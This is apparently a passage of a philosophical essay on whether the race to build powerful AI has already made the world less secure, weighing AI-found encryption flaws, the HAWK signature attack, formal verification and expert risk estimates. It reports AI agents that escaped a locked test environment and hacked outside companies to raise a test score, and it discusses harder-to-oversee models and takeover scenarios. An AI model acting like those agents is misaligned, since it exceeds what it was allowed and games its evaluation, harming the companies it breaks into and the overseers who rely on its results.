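Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build AI systems that outperform people at almost all intellectual work. Many researchers, including some who build these systems, fear that they could cause a catastrophe, though they have not done so so far. If the danger passes, the world will have been less secure for a time without being harmed, like the town whose decayed levee never broke. The townspeople didn't know they were in danger, however, while people have argued about the danger from AI for years.

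Someone who thinks the race has already cost the world something could reason as follows.

1. The race has created serious new threats or weakened the safeguards against old ones.
2. The threats that AI has removed do not make up for this.
3. The world is therefore less secure than it was.
4. A loss of security is a loss even if no catastrophe follows.
5. So the race has already cost the world something, whatever happens next.

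Herington rejects premise 4 for finished lives, and no evidence about AI will settle whether he is right. The first two premises are factual, but they can be assessed only for a specific good over a specific period. People in a boat drifting towards a waterfall may be safe for the next hour even though their chance of surviving the day has already fallen. Suppose the good is the survival of civilization. The AI systems of December 2026 are unlikely to end civilization in the coming week, so over a week it may be about as secure as it was ten years ago. Over thirty years, its objective security also depends on systems that nobody has built yet, if the present state of the world makes it likely that someone will build them.

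### Evidence that the race has added threats

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped from a locked testing environment. They reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI CEO Sam Altman later said that AI development may have to slow down to give society time to "harden".

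The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss it for that reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. He also said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors.

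*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, found that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives evidence of both a new threat and a new safeguard against it. It describes how several companies added protections to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

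A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The statement suggests that the people closest to the technology don't think anyone could reliably slow it down, though it doesn't show that a slowdown is necessary now. A car without brakes is less safe than a car with them even if the driver never needs to stop, and the lack of brakes matters more as the car speeds up.

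Most of these witnesses work for companies in the race. They know the systems better than outsiders do, but they also have a stake in how governments regulate AI. The July break-ins are better evidence for premise 1 because they did happen, regardless of anyone's predictions about the future.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to thinking of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. There can still be a fact about how secure the world is now, because a probability can depend on choices that people have not yet made. Suppose careful development would bring a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and careless development a 20 percent chance, and the two are equally likely. The chance of catastrophe is then 10.5 percent today, and anything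 that makes careful development more likely reduces it immediately.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that mistakes by developers could make the risks much worse, but doubts that careful development would make them small. If even careful development carried a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, today's figure in the example would be 15 percent, and more care could not bring it below 10. Amodei and Mowshowitz therefore disagree less about whether AI has added a threat than about how much of it people can still remove.

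### When encryption became less secure

The secrecy of messages matters less than the survival of civilization, but what has happened to it is easier to trace. Paoletto (2026) explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that encryption protects bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks, and helps keep hackers out of cars and electrical grids. It relies on mathematical problems that should take far too long to solve without the right key.

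On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not say which methods were affected, but said that the public faced no immediate threat. They said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed".

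People's messages might therefore have become less secure when people started using the flawed methods, when AI became able to find the flaws, or when the companies announced them.

Water presses on a weak spot in the levee whether or not anyone knows it is there, but a thief cannot use a mathematical flaw that nobody has found. Suppose a clinic sent an encrypted patient file in 2016 that has to stay private until 2036, and a hostile intelligence service copied it. If the service had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw in the encryption each year, the file would have a 98 percent chance of staying private for the full twenty years, so the patient's secret was fairly secure even though the flaw was there from the start.

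Suppose that from 2026 AI gives the service a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw each year. If the service hasn't found the flaw by then, the file has about a 60 percent chance of staying private for the remaining ten years, compared with 99 percent without AI.

The loss of security was probably gradual, rather than occurring entirely in 2026. If there was already a 1 in 2 chance in 2016 that such AI would exist ten years later, the file's chance of staying private until 2036 was about 79 percent on the day the clinic sent it. That chance then fell towards 60 percent as AI developed. On Herington's definition, security declines whenever it becomes more likely that a hostile party will find the flaw while the secret still matters. Of the three dates, the second is closest to this account.

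Someone who follows Stefánsson might correctly object that an ideal reasoner would have known all the mathematics in 2016, including the flaw. But the patient's security depends on whether the intelligence service finds the flaw in time, which mathematics alone does not determine.

The size of the change is unknown, but there is good evidence that AI has become much better at finding such flaws. The Hacker News (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a test released in July in which five models broke between 65 and 86 percent of the easier cryptographic schemes and between six and twelve schemes at full strength. This doesn't mean that AI can read ordinary encrypted traffic. Two days before the joint statement, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though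 they advised businesses to adopt new methods quickly.

The announcement most directly affected people's beliefs and feelings. The flaws themselves did not change during the week of confusing warnings described in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), but cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared. One US official felt it necessary to say that people did not need to hoard food.

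But the announcement may also have both lowered and raised objective security. Attackers learned from it that there was something to find, which is presumably one reason the companies kept their methods secret. It also gave everyone a reason to replace the weak methods sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own replacement up from several years away to the first half of 2027. If other organizations do the same, people who send messages in 2028 may be more secure than they would have been without the announcement.

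New encryption cannot protect a message that someone has already copied. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. A clinic can send its next file by a safer method, but an intelligence service that copied the last one still has it. Quantum computers may eventually be able to read that file anyway, so AI may only have made the danger arrive sooner. The earlier arrival matters for a secret that has to last until 2036 if AI can expose it before then and a quantum computer cannot.

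### A flawed lock that nobody used

A flaw in a system does not make anyone less secure if nobody relies on that system. HAWK is a method for producing digital signatures, which let people check who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. Its designers had entered it in a competition to become a US standard for signatures that even quantum computers could not forge. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK.

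*Summary of the HAWK attack* explains what went wrong. HAWK came with a proof that anyone who could forge its signatures could also solve a certain mathematical puzzle. The proof is correct, but the attack solves the puzzle itself, which is easier than the designers estimated when they chose the key size.

Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as an experimental system. No working product depended on it, and its designers withdrew it from the competition a day after Anthropic published the attack, so nobody's signatures became easier to forge. The discovery probably made people more secure, since HAWK might otherwise have become a standard that millions of people depended on by the time an attacker found the flaw.

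The flaws described in the joint statement are different because people were already using the affected methods. If the companies had found the same flaws in methods that existed only in research papers, the clinic's file would have been as secure as before.

### Comparing AI's dangers with its protections

AI can also remove threats, as HAWK and recent work on software verification show. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many programs share. The proofs establish particular security properties, in some cases after Claude fixed bugs. Such work used to take experts years. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

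A proof of this kind can rule out a type of failure for every input it covers, while ordinary testing checks only some inputs. HAWK's proof was also correct, but it did not make HAWK secure. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error, but only if they do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. An attacker may find a way in that none of the proofs cover.

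Assessing premise 2 requires comparing the threats AI adds with those it removes. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from other causes over some period would be 2 percent without AI, and AI reduces it to 1 percent through better medicine, forecasting and defence. If the risks are independent, AI raises the overall risk only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe in that period is above about 1 percent.

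| | Risk from other causes | Risk from AI | Chance of escaping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | none | 98% |
| More dangerous AI | 1% | 3% | about 96% |
| Less dangerous AI | 1% | 0.5% | about 98.5% |

With these invented figures, AI makes the world less secure only if its own risk is greater than about 1 percent. Evidence that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough to establish premise 3, since in the last row AI is dangerous and the world is still more secure with it.

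The result also depends on the comparison. We can tell whether the world has lost security by comparing it with an earlier time, but to tell whether the race has made it less secure, we should compare it with what would have happened without the race. Other risks might not have stayed at 2 percent in that case. If cheap biotechnology would have raised them to 4 percent, the world with the more dangerous AI is about as secure as it would have been without the race.

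Suppose AI had been developed more slowly, without a race, and this had reduced other risks only to 1.2 percent but added just 0.1 percent from AI, leaving a 98.7 percent chance of escaping both. The world in the last row would then be more secure than it was before AI but slightly less secure than it could have been without a race. Amodei, whose proposals concern this last comparison, thinks that stopping AI altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

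### What expert estimates can settle

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, held before the release of ChatGPT, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median specialist put the chance of extinction from AI at 3 percent and from all causes at 6 percent. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38 percent and 1 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control.

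These figures predate the events of 2026, and the groups disagree by a factor of about eight or more. They also leave out half of what premise 2 requires, because nobody asked how much AI would reduce the other risks. Medians for separate questions do not strictly add up, but we can use them to estimate roughly how much AI would have to have reduced those risks to offset its own danger. On the specialists' figures, about 3 percentage points of the total risk came from other causes, so AI would have to have cut those other risks by half, from 6 percent to 3. On the superforecasters' figures, it would have to have cut them from 1 percent to about 0.6.

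Nobody has shown whether the race to powerful AI has made the world less secure. The 123 libraries and the withdrawal of HAWK are real gains, but there is no known way to convert them into percentage points of catastrophic risk. So premise 2 remains unproven if the good is the survival of civilization.

The claim that the race has already reduced security is easier to defend for the clinic's file. No proof or cure that AI produces can take back a copy that a hostile service already has. If the file used one of the affected methods, AI has almost certainly made it less secure, without any offsetting gain.

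AI could make humanity less likely to survive while making most older people more likely to. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose a woman of seventy has a 20 percent chance of dying of disease in the next ten years, and AI will cut this to 10 percent but add a 3 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Her chance of surviving rises from 80 to about 87 percent. A man of twenty whose chance of dying of disease falls from 1 to 0.5 percent is worse off, because his chance of surviving drops from 99 to about 96.5 percent. As in the levee example, a shared threat can change people's security by different amounts, but here some people also become more secure while others become less so.

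### What each account of security implies

The different ways of understanding security do not agree about AI, partly because they require different evidence.

| Account | Has security fallen? | What we would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Unclear for catastrophe as a whole | The chance of catastrophe with AI and without it |
| Closeness | Yes for AI catastrophes, perhaps not for catastrophes in general | How little would have to change for each kind of catastrophe to happen |
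| Normalcy | Yes for limited AI disasters, unclear for a global one | Whether the disaster would need a special explanation |
| Assurance | Yes as far as AI itself is concerned | Whether effective protections exist and people can count on them |
| Planning | Probably not, on the estimates above | The risk over the length of a plan, and how sure a planner has to be |

Estimating the probability of an AI disaster raises an extreme form of the reference-class problem. There is only one world in which people are building powerful AI, so nobody can count how often such worlds end badly. The rate of disaster is zero if we group AI with past inventions, none of which ended civilization, but much higher if we group it with encounters between a species and a more intelligent one, because people have driven many species to extinction. Expert estimates are informed beliefs about the objective probability,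 which may not have an exact value.

We can judge how close a catastrophe is without such a count. If Amodei is right, OpenAI's agents needed only greater abilities to cause one, and companies are increasing those abilities quickly. A catastrophe of this kind was surely much further away in 2016, when no AI system could have planned a break-in.

But only the closest catastrophe counts on Pritchard's account, and nuclear war may have been just as close all along. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, but another officer might not have. If a nuclear catastrophe is still that close, then on Pritchard's account a new threat at the same distance or further away does not raise the overall risk of catastrophe. This seems wrong, since a person is in more danger when two loaded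 guns are pointed at her than when one is.

On the normic account, the risk of an event depends on how much explanation it would need if it happened. Before 2026, an attack by AI agents on outside companies to improve a test score would have needed a special explanation. After several incidents in the industry, another one would need much less. It doesn't follow that a global catastrophe would be normal. The normic risk is still low if a catastrophe could happen only after monitoring, network security and human intervention had all failed, and each failure would need its own explanation. The risk is high if we could normally expect a sufficiently capable system to get past all three. To know which is the case, we would have to know how models far more capable than today's will behave.

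The case that the race has already made the world less secure is strongest if security requires assurance, which Waldron understands as protection that people can count on beforehand. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for such protection because they thought it was missing, and Amodei's essay of November 2026 still describes legislation to provide it as a proposal. People may end up safe from AI, but for now they have little protection they can count on. This holds whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.4 percent or 5 percent.

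AI has also weakened assurance in cryptography, even where there may be no flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI point out in their statement that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. But surviving twenty years of attacks by people doesn't show that a method can survive attacks by AI. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic became "somewhat less confident" about the long-term prospects of the mathematics behind two of the new standards after separate research found a theoretical line of attack. That research does not make a practical attack possible. If the two standards turn out to be sound, messages that use them will have been secure all along, but for now people have less reason to rely on that.

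This kind of assurance can recover. If AI systems attack the new standards for years without success, people will have better grounds for trusting those standards than human effort alone could provide. Otto also describes the NSA's advice to make encryption easy to replace, so that organizations can switch methods quickly when one fails and do not need to be certain about any single method. The head of security at one encryption company expects the change to be hardest for organizations with little money or staff, so their customers may have to wait longer for it.

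On the planning account, the conclusion is surprisingly mild. If a plan is reasonable as long as it will probably succeed, a couple with a thirty-year mortgage can ignore a 3 percent risk of catastrophe over those thirty years. The risk would have to reach about 2.3 percent a year for a catastrophe before their last payment to be more likely than not. Under a stricter standard, such as a 97 percent chance of survival, they could plan thirty years ahead in the table's world without AI, but not in the one with the more dangerous AI. John's argument requires survival to be nearly certain, so the conclusion depends heavily on how close to certain it must be.

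People who need to keep a secret for a long time have a stronger complaint. An informant who agreed to talk in 2016 because the messages would stay private for decades relied on something that may no longer be true. If nobody ever reads the messages, the informant, like Bao, may still get everything the plan required.

### Fear of AI as evidence

Polls in which most people say that AI worries them do not show that the world has lost objective security. Questions about worry measure felt security, and questions about the likelihood of a catastrophe measure believed security, which may be better informed but is still a belief. If a pollster had asked Americans on November 30, 2026, and again five days later, how safe their bank accounts were, the second poll would probably have found more fear, although the mathematics of encryption had not changed and the companies already knew about the flaws.

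Neither calm nor fear proves whether people are secure. In early 2026, hardly anyone outside the field worried about flaws in the mathematics behind their bank's website, even though those flaws existed. On Waldron's account, fear of AI matters in its own right, and it can make people give up plans they would have lived to complete. But the July break-ins are better evidence of whether the race has endangered people than a survey of their feelings.

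### Ord's existential security

The philosopher Toby Ord applies the idea of security to humanity as a whole in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential risk as a risk of extinction or of some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. He says humanity has reached "existential security" when this risk is low and stays low.

The second condition is demanding. At a constant risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would probably survive the next century but would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred centuries. Ord estimated the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values. Natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes accounted for only about 1 in 10,000.

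By this standard, the race cannot have deprived humanity of existential security, because humanity never had it. Ord dates the start of the present period of high risk to the first atomic explosion in 1945. The risk before then was low, but nothing ensured that it would stay low once people learned to build more powerful weapons. In this respect humanity is like Bao, who never had Carol's odds to lose.

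The race could still have made humanity less likely to reach existential security, or more likely if AI helps people prevent pandemics and wars and they learn to control AI itself. So premise 2 raises the same difficulty here, over a much longer period.

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a reason to look for losses of security well before any catastrophe. Most discussions of AI existential risk concern a sudden disaster, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. Kasirzadeh describes how smaller harms from AI could also gradually weaken political and economic institutions until a shock they would once have survived causes a collapse. Even if the shock never came, a society that could no longer withstand one would be less secure, just as the town was when the river had washed out the soil but the water was still low.

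If AI endangers the world by weakening its protections, we should already be able to see damage to particular ones, such as encryption, courts and the means of overseeing AI systems. Encryption is the clearest case so far, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI put old secrets at greater risk, but it also gave people a reason to protect new ones and some of the means to do so.
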